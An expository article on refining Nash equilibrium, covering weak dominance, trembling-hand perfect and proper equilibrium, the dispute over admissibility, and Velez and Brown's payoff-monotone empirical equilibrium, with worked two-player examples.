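# Payoff-monotone choice and the refinement of Nash equilibrium: which weakly dominated equilibria survive

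## Nash equilibrium, weak dominance and the need for refinements

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do as well as on her own choice. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of which look unreasonable, so game theorists have proposed rules, called refinements, for excluding the implausible ones. Almost all of these rules exclude every equilibrium in which somebody uses a weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one, whatever the others do. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019) proposes a more lenient rule. It keeps a Nash equilibrium if one can get as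 close to it as one likes with behaviour in which players choose one action more often than another only when it gives them a higher payoff. The equilibria that remain are called empirical equilibria, and some of them contain weakly dominated actions.

### Games and equilibria

A finite normal-form game consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Payoffs already account for a player's attitude to risk, so a player who faces uncertainty wants the highest average payoff. A two-player game can be written as a table in which player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

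A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives two readings of these probabilities: a player may deliberately randomise, or the probabilities may describe what the other players believe she will do. Experimenters read them as the frequencies with which people choose each action, and this reading matters most for Velez and Brown's test. A profile consists of one mixed strategy for each player. In an interior profile, every action of every player has positive probability.

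The expected payoff of player i under a profile σ is her average payoff over everything that might happen:

U_i(σ) = Σ σ_1(a_1) × σ_2(a_2) × … × σ_n(a_n) × u_i(a_1, a_2, …, a_n)

The sum runs over all combinations of actions. Here σ_j(a_j) is the probability that player j takes action a_j, and u_i is player i's payoff from the combination. The probabilities multiply because the players choose independently.

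A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so it is a best response exactly when every action it uses is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. Without mixing there may be none, as in matching pennies. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. In the equilibrium, both players show each side with probability one half.

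An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is her only best response, so that switching to any other strategy would lower her payoff. Many equilibria are not strict. In these, at least one player has another strategy that would give her the same payoff, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason why she should not switch to it.

### Strict and weak dominance

One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff against every combination of the others' actions. The player does worse with the strictly dominated action whatever she believes the others will do, so no Nash equilibrium gives it positive probability.

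An action is weakly dominated if another action never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination of the others' actions. If the others play only combinations against which the two actions tie, the dominated action does as well as the one that dominates it and may even be a best response. This can happen only when some combination of the others' actions has probability zero. Against an interior profile, every combination has positive probability, so the dominated action has a strictly lower expected payoff. A weakly dominated action also cannot belong to a strict equilibrium, because whenever it is a best response, the action that dominates it is one too.

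The smallest illustration is a two-by-two game from Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **a2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses b1. Then a1 gives player 1 an expected payoff of q, and a2 gives her 0. If q is positive, a1 is her only best response. If q is zero, both actions give her 0, so both are best responses. The same holds for player 2, with p, the probability that player 1 chooses a1, in place of q.

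The game has exactly two Nash equilibria, (a1, b1) and (a2, b2). If q is positive, player 1 plays a1 for certain. Player 2's only best response is then b1, so q must be 1. If q is zero, player 2 plays b2, which is a best response only if p is also zero, since b1 would otherwise give her a higher payoff. The equilibrium (a1, b1) is strict and gives each player a payoff of 1. In (a2, b2), both players use weakly dominated actions and get 0.

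The equilibrium (a2, b2) is hard to believe. Player 1 does equally well with a1 and a2 if she is certain that player 2 will choose b2, but a1 is better if she allows even one chance in a million that player 2 will choose b1.

The same point can be made with limits, which most refinements use in some form. A sequence of profiles converges to a limit profile if, for each player, the probability of each action approaches its probability in the limit profile. In Myerson's game, let each player choose her first action with probability 1/k and her second with probability 1 − 1/k, for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. These profiles converge to (a2, b2). But in every one of them, each player's first action has an expected payoff of 1/k and her second has 0, so the dominated actions a2 and b2 are best responses only at the limit. For k above 2, both players choose the worse action more than half the time, and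 they do so more often as k grows.

### What refinements do

A low payoff alone does not make an equilibrium implausible in this sense. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, distinguish refinement, which looks for conditions that any reasonable way of playing must meet, from selection, which tries to predict a single equilibrium. In their example, the players get 10 each from one pair of matching choices, 1 each from the other pair, and nothing if they fail to match. The equilibrium that pays 1 each is unattractive, but Hillas and Kohlberg are willing to call it self-enforcing. A player strictly prefers the low-paying choice as long as she puts the probability that the other player makes the high-paying choice below 1/11. By contrast, any doubt at all about the other player's choice is enough to upset (a2, b2).

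The search for refinements began with a different kind of example, given by Reinhard Selten in 1965. Player 1 can stop the game, which gives her 2 and player 2 5, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses between L, which gives player 1 4 and player 2 1, and R, which gives both players 0. If player 2 plans to choose R, player 1 does best to stop. If player 1 stops, player 2 never has to carry out her plan, so it doesn't lower her payoff. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out. L weakly dominates R, so the problem again comes from a dominated action that doesn't lower the player's payoff at the equilibrium. Here, though, the dominated action also affects the other player's choice, because the threat of R keeps player 1 from passing.

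The simplest principle that excludes both examples is admissibility, the requirement that no player put positive probability on a weakly dominated action. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, counts it among the most basic tenets of game theory. Intuitively, a player has no reason to risk a weakly dominated action, because it never does better than the action that dominates it and does worse against some unexpected play by the others. Hillas and Kohlberg interpret admissibility as the view that actions with probability zero in the expected play still matter when a player breaks ties.

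The case for avoiding dominated actions is strong for a player who has doubts about the others, but it is hard to explain where those doubts come from. Samuelson traces the difficulty to a conflict between two assumptions. The first is that players avoid dominated actions because they cannot be sure what their opponents will do. The second is that everybody knows that everybody avoids dominated actions, which lets players rule out some of their opponents' actions and removes the reason for caution about them. Samuelson shows that in some games assuming such common knowledge leads to a contradiction.

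A small game from Hillas and Kohlberg illustrates a related problem. Player 1 chooses T, M or B, and player 2 chooses L or R. T gives player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 chooses L and 1 if she chooses R, while M and B always give 0. Player 2 gets 1 if the actions chosen are (M, L) or (B, R), and 0 otherwise.

T strictly dominates both M and B, so player 1 will choose T, and against T player 2 gets 0 whatever she does. If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R in the remaining game, and player 2 should choose L. If we delete M first, R weakly dominates L, and she should choose R. Deleting dominated actions one after another can therefore lead to either answer, depending on the order. Admissibility applied once, to the full game, excludes neither L nor R. Choosing between them requires a view about whether player 1 is more likely to play M or B, though neither should happen, and the idea of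 caution does not provide one.

### Certainty, and what people do

The case for admissibility is also in tension with Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and the usual justification is that she has come to expect those strategies through reasoning or experience. If her expectations are correct and she is certain of them, she loses nothing by playing a weakly dominated action that ties with the best alternative. Avoiding that action protects her only against play that, by hypothesis, she has no reason to expect.

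Weakly dominated bids can affect who wins an auction. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $3.50 and may bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, with no sale if there is a tie for the highest bid. A bid of $4 is at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. Bidding $7 instead of $4 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and the bidder then wins the object but pays more than they value it.

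Now add a rival who values the object at $1.50, and suppose that she bids $7 while the first bidder bids $0. The rival wins, pays nothing and gains $1.50, the most she could get. The first bidder cannot bid more than $7 and can at best tie, so no other bid would be better for her than $0. These bids form a Nash equilibrium, but both are weakly dominated, and the object goes to the person who values it less.

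Under admissibility, an auction designer can ignore such an equilibrium. Velez and Brown (2023), in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium*, think this too optimistic because people do choose dominated actions. Laboratory subjects overbid in second-price auctions, for example. Velez and Brown report that weakly dominated behaviour can persist even when the frequencies of play are close to a Nash equilibrium, so play that has not yet settled cannot explain all of it. But treating every Nash equilibrium as plausible seems to them too pessimistic. Hardly anyone would expect to see (a2, b2) in Myerson's game, for example.

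The two main ways to refine Nash equilibrium both examine behaviour near an equilibrium. The first allows for small mistakes. Every player takes every action with at least some tiny probability, and an equilibrium survives only if each player's strategy can still be a best response when the others make such mistakes. Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium uses this test, and Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires mistakes that lose more payoff to be much rarer than those that lose less. A weakly dominated action is never a best response when the others play all their actions with positive probability, so the test rejects every equilibrium that uses one. This gives a reason for admissibility, the requirement that players avoid weakly dominated actions.

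Velez and Brown instead require that behaviour near the equilibrium follow payoffs. Players need only choose one action more often than another when it pays more; they need not be almost perfect maximisers who occasionally make mistakes. Under this requirement, a dominated action can never be chosen more often than the action that dominates it. This rules out (a2, b2), since a2 would have to be chosen almost always. But a dominated action that pays only slightly less may still be chosen a substantial share of the time. In *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019; current version November 2026), Velez and Brown call the equilibria that survive approximate payoff-monotone equilibria, and these still include some weakly dominated ones.

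The two approaches give different results in Hillas and Kohlberg's game. If player 1's mistakes may be of any kind, player 2 can justify L by assuming that M is the more likely mistake, or R by assuming that B is. If choice frequencies follow payoffs, M and B must be equally frequent, because both give player 1 a payoff of zero. L and R then give player 2 equal payoffs, so she must choose each half the time.

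## Trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium

To rule out the empty threat in his 1965 example, Selten first required equilibrium play in every part of a sequential game that could stand as a game of its own. This requirement was too weak, and in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) admitted that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature. His new definition allows for mistakes. As van Damme describes the model, a player who has to move suffers from "momentary insanity" with a small probability, in which case some unspecified psychological mechanism determines her action, and every action has a positive probability. Mistakes are independent of one another, and players take them into account when they choose. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these disturbed games as the probability of a mistake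 goes to zero.

### Perfect equilibrium

For normal-form games, Myerson found an equivalent definition that does without the insanity. Write U_i(a, σ) for player i's expected payoff if she plays action a while the others follow the profile σ. For a small positive number ε, an interior profile σ is ε-perfect if

σ_i(a) ≤ ε whenever U_i(a, σ) < U_i(b, σ) for some action b.

In an ε-perfect profile, every action that is not a best response has probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero.

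Equivalently, some sequence of interior profiles converges to the equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every profile in the sequence. If an action has positive probability in the limit, its probability along the sequence eventually exceeds ε, so it must be a best response to those profiles. Conversely, an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses has a probability that goes to zero along the sequence.

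In Myerson's two-by-two game, neither a2 nor b2 is ever a best response to an interior profile. Every ε-perfect profile therefore puts probability at least 1 − ε on each of a1 and b1, so (a1, b1) is the only perfect equilibrium.

One suitable sequence is enough, so both L and R belong to perfect equilibria in Hillas and Kohlberg's game.

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. If players must choose each action with at least some small probability, the restricted game still has an equilibrium, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that Nash used. As this minimum shrinks to zero, the equilibria form a sequence in a closed and bounded set. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, then uses the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to show that a subsequence converges. Its limit is a perfect equilibrium.

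### Why perfection implies admissibility

Suppose that a strategy m weakly dominates player i's action d. Here m may be a single action or a mixture of several. Take any interior profile σ and compare the two expected payoffs:

U_i(m, σ) − U_i(d, σ) = Σ P(c) × [u_i(m, c) − u_i(d, c)]

The sum runs over all combinations c of the other players' actions, and P(c) is the probability of c under σ. No bracket is negative, because m never gives a lower payoff than d, and at least one is positive, because m sometimes gives a higher payoff. Every P(c) is positive because σ is interior, so the sum is positive and d is not a best response to σ. In an ε-perfect profile, d therefore has a probability of at most ε, so its probability is zero in the limit.

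This proof does not depend on the size of the sum. If the payoffs of m and d differ only against a combination with a probability of one in a billion, their expected payoffs are almost equal, but the probability of d must still vanish.

The converse is more delicate. It holds for two players, but only if one counts dominance by and among mixed strategies. Consider these payoffs to player 1:

| | L | C | R |
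|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **c** | x | x | 1 |

If x is 1, neither a nor b alone dominates c, but an equal mixture of them does, since it pays 1.5 against L or C and ties against R. If x is 2, all three actions are undominated, but c dominates the equal mixture of a and b. If player 2 also gets the same payoff whatever happens, that mixture and R form a Nash equilibrium in which both players use only undominated actions. This equilibrium isn't perfect, because c pays more than the mixture against every interior strategy of player 2.

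Van Damme shows that in a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect if and only if neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. The key step is that an undominated strategy is always a best response to some interior strategy of the opponent. In equilibrium it is also a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and therefore to any mixture of the two. Mixtures whose weight on the equilibrium strategy approaches one form the sequence that perfection requires.

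With three players, a Nash equilibrium in undominated actions need not be trembling-hand perfect, because an undominated action may be a best response only if the two opponents tend to make mistakes together. Suppose player 2 chooses between L, which always gives her a payoff of 1, and R, which always gives her 0. Player 3 chooses between W, which always gives 1, and E, which always gives 0. Player 1's action T gives her 1 except against (R, E), where it gives 0. Her action B gives 1 against (L, W) and (R, E), and 0 otherwise.

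The profile (B, L, W) is a Nash equilibrium, and B is undominated because it does better than T against (R, E). But suppose that player 2 slips to R with probability α and player 3 independently slips to E with probability β. T's expected payoff then exceeds B's by α + β − 3αβ, which is positive when α and β are small, since one slip is much more likely than two. So (B, L, W) is not perfect. Hillas and Kohlberg still regard normal-form perfection as a reasonable expression of admissibility when players treat their opponents' choices as independent.

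The results above concern the normal form. In a sequential game, players can also make Selten's mistakes at their own later moves, and a weakly dominated strategy may then survive. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a game in which player 1 either keeps the move or hands it to player 2. Whoever has the move then chooses whether both players get a payoff of 1 or both get 0. Keeping the move and choosing 1 weakly dominates handing it over, but player 1 may hand it over if she thinks player 2 is less likely to make a mistake than she is.

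### Myerson's objection

Perfection permits any pattern of mistakes, however foolish, and Myerson saw that this makes it sensitive to actions that nobody would use. When he gave each player in his two-by-two game a third, dominated action, (a2, b2) became perfect. Lecture notes from KTH (2013), the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, make the point with a firm that considers entering a monopolist's market:

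| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Blunder** | −4, 0 | −4, 1 |

Without the last row, Accommodate weakly dominates Fight, and (Stay out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium that rests on an empty threat and is not perfect. Adding the last row, the blunder, makes this equilibrium perfect, though it should change nothing, since the blunder is worse for the firm than either alternative whatever the monopolist does. Fight is the better reply to a blunder, so it becomes a best response if the monopolist thinks a blunder is more than twice as likely as entry. The firm then does well to stay out.

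### Proper equilibrium

Myerson's remedy was to tie the probability of a mistake to its cost. An interior profile σ is ε-proper if

σ_i(a) ≤ ε × σ_i(b) whenever U_i(a, σ) < U_i(b, σ).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. If ε is 1/100 and a player's actions all have different payoffs, she takes the second-best action at most 1/100 as often as the best, and the third-best at most 1/10,000 as often as the best. Any action that is not a best response has probability at most ε, so every proper equilibrium is perfect and uses no dominated action.

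In the entry game, a blunder always gives the firm a lower payoff than entry, so proper equilibrium requires it to be far less likely. The monopolist then does strictly better by accommodating, the firm does better by entering, and only (Enter, Accommodate) is proper. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, M and B always give player 1 the same payoff, so the definition does not limit their relative probability. L, R and every mixture of them therefore remain part of proper equilibria.

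The proof that every finite game has a proper equilibrium also begins with a fixed point. Fix ε below 1, let n be the largest number of actions any player has, and give every action a minimum probability of ε^n / n. For any profile σ, consider each player's strategies that respect this minimum and satisfy the ε-proper inequalities given her payoffs under σ.

Every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium. Given any strategy profile and any ε between 0 and 1, a player can choose each action with probability proportional to ε^r, where r is the number of her actions that pay strictly more. An action that pays less than another then has at most ε times its probability, and no probability falls below a fixed positive minimum. The strategies that satisfy these two conditions form a convex set, because the conditions are linear inequalities. If a sequence of profiles converges, any limit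 of the corresponding strategies satisfies the conditions at the limit profile. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a profile in which every player's strategy satisfies the conditions given that same profile, so the profile is ε-proper. As ε goes to zero, some sequence of these profiles converges to a proper equilibrium.

Proper equilibrium does not fully meet Myerson's own objection, however. Van Damme discusses a game, adapted from one of Kohlberg's, in which player 1 can take an outside option O:

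| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

O strictly dominates B. Without B, L weakly dominates R, so the equilibrium (O, R) fails even admissibility. Adding B, again an action that player 1 would never choose, makes (O, R) proper. When player 2 almost always plays R, B gives player 1 a higher payoff than A, so player 2 should expect B if player 1 does not play O, and R is the best reply to B.

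### Mistakes by otherwise perfect players

Both concepts describe a player who responds without error to vanishing errors by others, who are otherwise as rational as she is. Hillas and Kohlberg note that these errors may be real slips or may represent a player's incomplete confidence about what the others will do. Robert Aumann argued that such noise is necessary because a strong form of rationality requires players to assign some small probability to each other's irrationality. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They think one can sensibly analyse a game without mistakes, and that a theorist who believes in mistakes can write them into the rules.

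The ranking of mistakes in proper equilibrium needs a separate justification. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticises Myerson's thought experiment for not explaining why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones. Models of control costs, in which a player loses payoff by making an action's probability small, are meant to derive the frequencies of mistakes rather than assume them.

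On either reading, errors must be rarer than they are in ordinary choice data. If a tenth of the people in an experiment choose an action that costs them a cent, their behaviour is not ε-perfect for any ε below one tenth. The same limit applies if the action costs them only a hundredth of a cent.

### The dispute over admissibility

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made the best-known case for admissibility in 1986. As van Damme reports it, they regarded a game as a collection of simultaneous one-person decision problems, so a solution should agree with the standard theory of individual decisions. A basic postulate of that theory, in their view, is that a rational person never chooses a weakly dominated strategy. Kenneth Arrow had already called this rule "extremely reasonable" in 1951. Kohlberg and Mertens also wanted solutions to survive the deletion of dominated strategies. Since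 different orders of deletion can leave different equilibria, they concluded that a game's solution must in general be a set of equilibria.

In a game, though, the other players follow the rule too, which is the source of the contradiction that Samuelson found. A two-by-two game is enough to produce it:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If player 2 might play R, T weakly dominates B, so player 1 should play T. Player 2, who knows this, should play L. But if player 1 knows that player 2 will play L, T and B give player 1 the same payoff, and neither dominates the other. Player 1 might then play B, so player 2 might play R, which was the starting assumption. No pair of choice sets is therefore consistent with common knowledge that both players choose from all their undominated strategies.

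One could avoid this problem by letting players choose from only some of their undominated strategies. Samuelson replies that a principle other than admissibility would then exclude the rest. He also shows that when each player has a dominant strategy, one that weakly dominates all her others, common knowledge of admissibility need not confine the players to it. Another strategy may do just as well once a player knows enough about her opponents.

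Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) redefine certainty by giving each player a list of beliefs in order of priority. She compares actions by their expected payoff under the first belief, turns to the second only to break a tie, and so on down the list. Suppose every combination of the others' actions has positive probability under at least one belief. An action that dominates another then does at least as well under every belief, and strictly better under the first belief that gives weight to a combination where their payoffs differ, so she never chooses the dominated action.

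In the game above, player 1's first belief can be that player 2 plays L, and her second that player 2 plays R. T and B give her the same payoff under the first belief, but T gives her more under the second, so she chooses T. Player 2's first belief can be that player 1 plays T, and he can still play L, which is consistent with player 1's first belief. Blume and colleagues use ordered beliefs of this kind to characterise both trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium. Proper equilibrium also requires each player to regard an opponent's action as infinitely more likely than any action the opponent likes less.

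This makes caution coherent, but the caution still comes from assuming that the list includes every combination of actions. Someone who has learned from long experience that player 2 always plays L may have no second belief, or may not use it.

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, study what players can believe about one another's caution. They replace knowledge that the others are rational with a weaker attitude, "assumption", which amounts to regarding the others' rationality as infinitely more likely than their irrationality. If everyone is rational, assumes that the others are, and so on, the strategies played belong to a "self-admissible set". Roughly, each strategy in the set is undominated both in the whole game and when the opponents keep to the set. However, the infinite chain of assumptions can become impossible when the model contains a rich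 enough variety of possible beliefs.

Doubts about payoffs pose a different challenge. In Myerson's two-by-two game, adding any positive amount to both players' payoffs at (a2, b2) makes that equilibrium strict. Hillas and Kohlberg report a general result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine that every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing if an unexpected action can be a sign that the game differs from its description, including in the other players' payoffs. Admissibility therefore depends heavily on exact ties, but the argument cannot serve as a refinement because it excludes no Nash equilibrium, not even (a2, b2).

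Most newer refinements still exclude weakly dominated strategies. In *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, Milgrom and Mollner (2017) define a test-set equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is undominated both in the whole game and when at most one player switches from the equilibrium to another best response. In two-player games, every proper equilibrium is a test-set equilibrium, and every test-set equilibrium is perfect.

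He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, likewise call admissibility a fundamental requirement for rational decisions. Their motivating example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. One bidder values the object between 0 and 5 and always bids 5. The other values it between 7 and 8 and always bids 6. The low bidder loses nothing by bidding 5, because she never wins, but a bid of 0 weakly dominates it. Her bid of 5 also makes 6 the other bidder's best bid, so ruling it out changes the price the theory predicts.

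## What it means for choice probabilities to follow payoffs

Velez and Brown's test compares how often a player chooses each action with what that action pays her. A profile σ is weakly payoff-monotone if, for every player i and any two of her actions a and b,

σ_i(a) > σ_i(b) only if U_i(a, σ) > U_i(b, σ).

As before, U_i(a, σ) is player i's expected payoff from action a when the others follow σ. It depends on what the others actually do, including their mistakes, so anyone who knows the game's payoffs and how often each action was chosen can check the condition without knowing what the players believed.

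### Equal payoffs require equal probabilities

The condition is often easier to use as its contrapositive: if a's payoff to player i is no higher than b's, she chooses a no more often than b. She may still choose them equally often when a's payoff is strictly lower. When the payoffs are equal, the condition applies in both directions, so she must choose a and b with equal probability.

No action has a higher payoff than a best response, so a player whose choices are weakly payoff-monotone never chooses any action more often than a best response. If she has K actions, she chooses each best response with probability at least 1/K. This is a low standard of skill. Uniform play by everybody is weakly payoff-monotone in every game, because someone who picks uniformly never chooses one action more often than another.

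The rule for ties is more demanding. Velez and Brown mention a game, suggested by Yuval Heller, in which every payoff is zero. Every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but only uniform play is weakly payoff-monotone. One could object that people who face equally good options may favour the first on the list or the one with a familiar name. Any such habit violates the condition because it makes choice probabilities differ when payoffs are equal.

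### Weak and full payoff monotonicity

Velez and Brown also define a stricter condition. A profile is payoff-monotone, without the "weakly", if for every player and any two of her actions

σ_i(a) ≥ σ_i(b) if and only if U_i(a, σ) ≥ U_i(b, σ).

In a payoff-monotone profile, actions with equal payoffs must still be equally likely, but an action that pays strictly more must also be strictly more likely. Every payoff-monotone profile is weakly payoff-monotone.

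Suppose player 1 can choose A, B or C. A always gives her a payoff of 5, and B always gives her 3. C gives her 6 if player 2 chooses L and 0 if player 2 chooses R. If player 2 chooses L with probability q, the expected payoff of C is 6q. The table shows whether player 1's part of the profile meets each condition at two values of q.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | q = 1/2 (payoffs 5, 3, 3) | q = 1/6 (payoffs 5, 3, 1) |
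|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | weak and full | weak only |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | neither | weak and full |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | neither | neither |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | weak only | weak only |
| 1, 0, 0 | weak and full | weak only |

In the second row, player 1 chooses B more often than C. This violates the condition when q is 1/2, because the two actions have equal payoffs, but not when q is 1/6, because B's payoff is then higher. The third row fails in both columns, yet it would meet both conditions if q were 3/4, since C's payoff would then be 4.5. The condition therefore applies to the whole profile rather than to one player's strategy alone, and player 2's choices must also follow her payoffs, given what player 1 does.

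The last row shows a player who always takes her best action. When q is 1/6, her choice probabilities are only weakly payoff-monotone, because B has a higher payoff than C but she never chooses either.

Both conditions are ordinal: they use only the order of the expected payoffs. If two actions have expected payoffs of 5 and 4.99, a player may choose the better one 99% of the time. If the expected payoffs are 5 and 0, she may still choose the worse one 49% of the time. Doubling every payoff doesn't affect whether either condition holds. The sizes of the payoffs in the original table still matter because they help determine the order of the expected payoffs. If C's payoff against L were 60 instead of 6, C would still be the best reply to L and the worst to R, but its expected payoff at q = 1/6 would rise from 1 to 10, making it player 1's best action.

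A small change in q can also remove the restriction on ties. At q = 1/2, player 1 must choose B and C equally often. At q = 0.499, C pays 2.994, slightly less than B, and she may choose A half the time, B half the time and C never.

### Nash equilibria that violate the condition

In a Nash equilibrium, every action that is not a best response has probability zero, so only ties among best responses can cause a violation. A Nash equilibrium is therefore weakly payoff-monotone exactly when each player divides her probability equally among all her best responses. Strict equilibria qualify because each player has only one best response. The equilibrium of matching pennies qualifies because both players choose each side half the time. In Myerson's two-by-two game, (a2, b2) fails because each player has two best responses and uses only one.

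Most mixed equilibria fail too. Goeree and Louis (2021), in *M Equilibrium*, use this game of chicken:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Let x and y be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose A. Player 1 gets 6(1 − y) from A and 2 − y from B, so A is better for her when y is below 4/5. Player 2 gets 10(1 − x) from A and 2 − x from B, so A is better for her when x is below 8/9. In the mixed equilibrium, x is 8/9 and y is 4/5, so both players are indifferent between A and B. Both still choose A far more often, so the profile is not weakly payoff-monotone.

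But there are payoff-monotone profiles arbitrarily close to the equilibrium at x = 8/9 and y = 4/5. If x is 0.88 and y is 0.79, player 1's payoff is 1.26 from A and 1.21 from B, while player 2's is 1.20 from A and 1.12 from B. Both players have a reason to choose A more often. Raising x and y towards 8/9 and 4/5 shrinks these differences but does not reverse them before the limit. There are no such profiles near (a2, b2). Velez and Brown therefore require an equilibrium to be a limit of weakly payoff-monotone profiles, but it need not be one itself.

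### Conditions that leave ties free

Best response is stricter than weak payoff monotonicity because it rules out every inferior action, but looser because it lets a player divide her probability among tied best actions in any way. It also doesn't depend on how the inferior actions compare with one another. Goeree and Louis (2018) illustrate this in *M Equilibrium*, an earlier version of their paper, with three actions that all pay different amounts. The actions can be ranked by payoff in six ways, but there are only three possible best responses, one for each action that might pay most.

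Myerson's ε-proper condition caps the probability of a worse action at ε times that of a better one. This ranks the inferior actions but allows actions with equal payoffs to have different probabilities. In the example with A, B and C, suppose q is 1/2 and player 1 chooses the actions with probabilities 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. These probabilities satisfy the ε-proper inequalities for ε = 0.1, although B is seven times as likely as C and has the same payoff. The probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 are payoff-monotone, but they satisfy the inequalities only if ε is at least 0.5.

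A still weaker condition runs from payoffs to probabilities. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, call it expectation-monotonicity:

if U_i(a, σ) > U_i(b, σ), then σ_i(a) ≥ σ_i(b).

Weak payoff monotonicity combines this condition with the rule that actions with equal payoffs are equally likely. Without that rule, every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition. If b has a lower expected payoff than a in a Nash equilibrium, b is not a best response and has probability zero, so a is at least as likely. Even (a2, b2) satisfies the condition, because each player's actions have equal payoffs in that equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and colleagues treat payoffs as sums of money, in which case using the condition also assumes that players are risk-neutral.

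Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, build a theory of play on a similar condition alone. In a rank-dependent choice equilibrium, the choice probabilities have the same ranking as the expected payoffs. The theory predicts a set of profiles instead of a single point, so it might seem to fit any data, but Goeree and colleagues show that the set's share of all profiles shrinks factorially as the number of actions grows. A player with five actions can put their probabilities in 120 different orders, and if no payoffs tie, only one of these matches the order of the payoffs. So whatever the other players do, only 1/120 of the player's mixed strategies satisfy the condition. The same count applies to weak payoff monotonicity, which is therefore easier to refute than it may seem.

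### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis extend the idea to players whose beliefs are wrong. Let ω_i be what player i believes about the others' play, and let U_i(a, ω_i) be the expected payoff from a if that belief were true. Their 2021 definition imposes two conditions for every player and any two of her actions:

- If U_i(a, ω_i) > U_i(b, ω_i), then σ_i(a) > σ_i(b).
- U_i(a, ω_i) > U_i(b, ω_i) if and only if U_i(a, σ) > U_i(b, σ).

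The first condition requires choice probabilities to follow believed payoffs. The second, which Goeree and Louis call consequential unbiasedness, requires believed payoffs to have the same order as true payoffs. An M equilibrium consists of a set of interior choice profiles and a set of beliefs. Every profile in the first set meets both conditions with every belief in the second. Both sets are as large as possible, and each also includes its limit points.

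In one M equilibrium of the game of chicken, player 1 chooses A with probability x between 1/2 and 8/9, and player 2 chooses A with probability y between 1/2 and 4/5. Player 1 may hold any belief that y is between 0 and 4/5. If she thinks that player 2 chooses A one time in ten, she is badly wrong, but A is her better action under both her belief and the true frequencies. Goeree and Louis see no need for players to change beliefs when the change would not affect their choices. They adopted this looser standard because people in experiments often state incorrect beliefs about their opponents.

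For refining Nash equilibrium, how a definition treats ties matters more than how it treats beliefs. Velez and Brown object that M equilibrium can contain isolated Nash equilibria that weakly payoff-monotone behaviour never approaches, citing (a2, b2) as an example. Their objection is correct for the 2018 definition, which lets players give some actions probability zero and does not restrict the probabilities of tied actions. If each player is certain that the other will choose the second action, as at (a2, b2), each player's own actions tie, so the definition allows any probabilities for them.

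Both players are indifferent between their actions at (a2, b2), but any chance of b1 makes a1 strictly better for player 1, and any chance of a1 makes b1 strictly better for player 2. So no other profile nearby qualifies, and (a2, b2) is a single-point M equilibrium. The game's only other M equilibrium contains the profiles in which both players choose their first action at least half the time.

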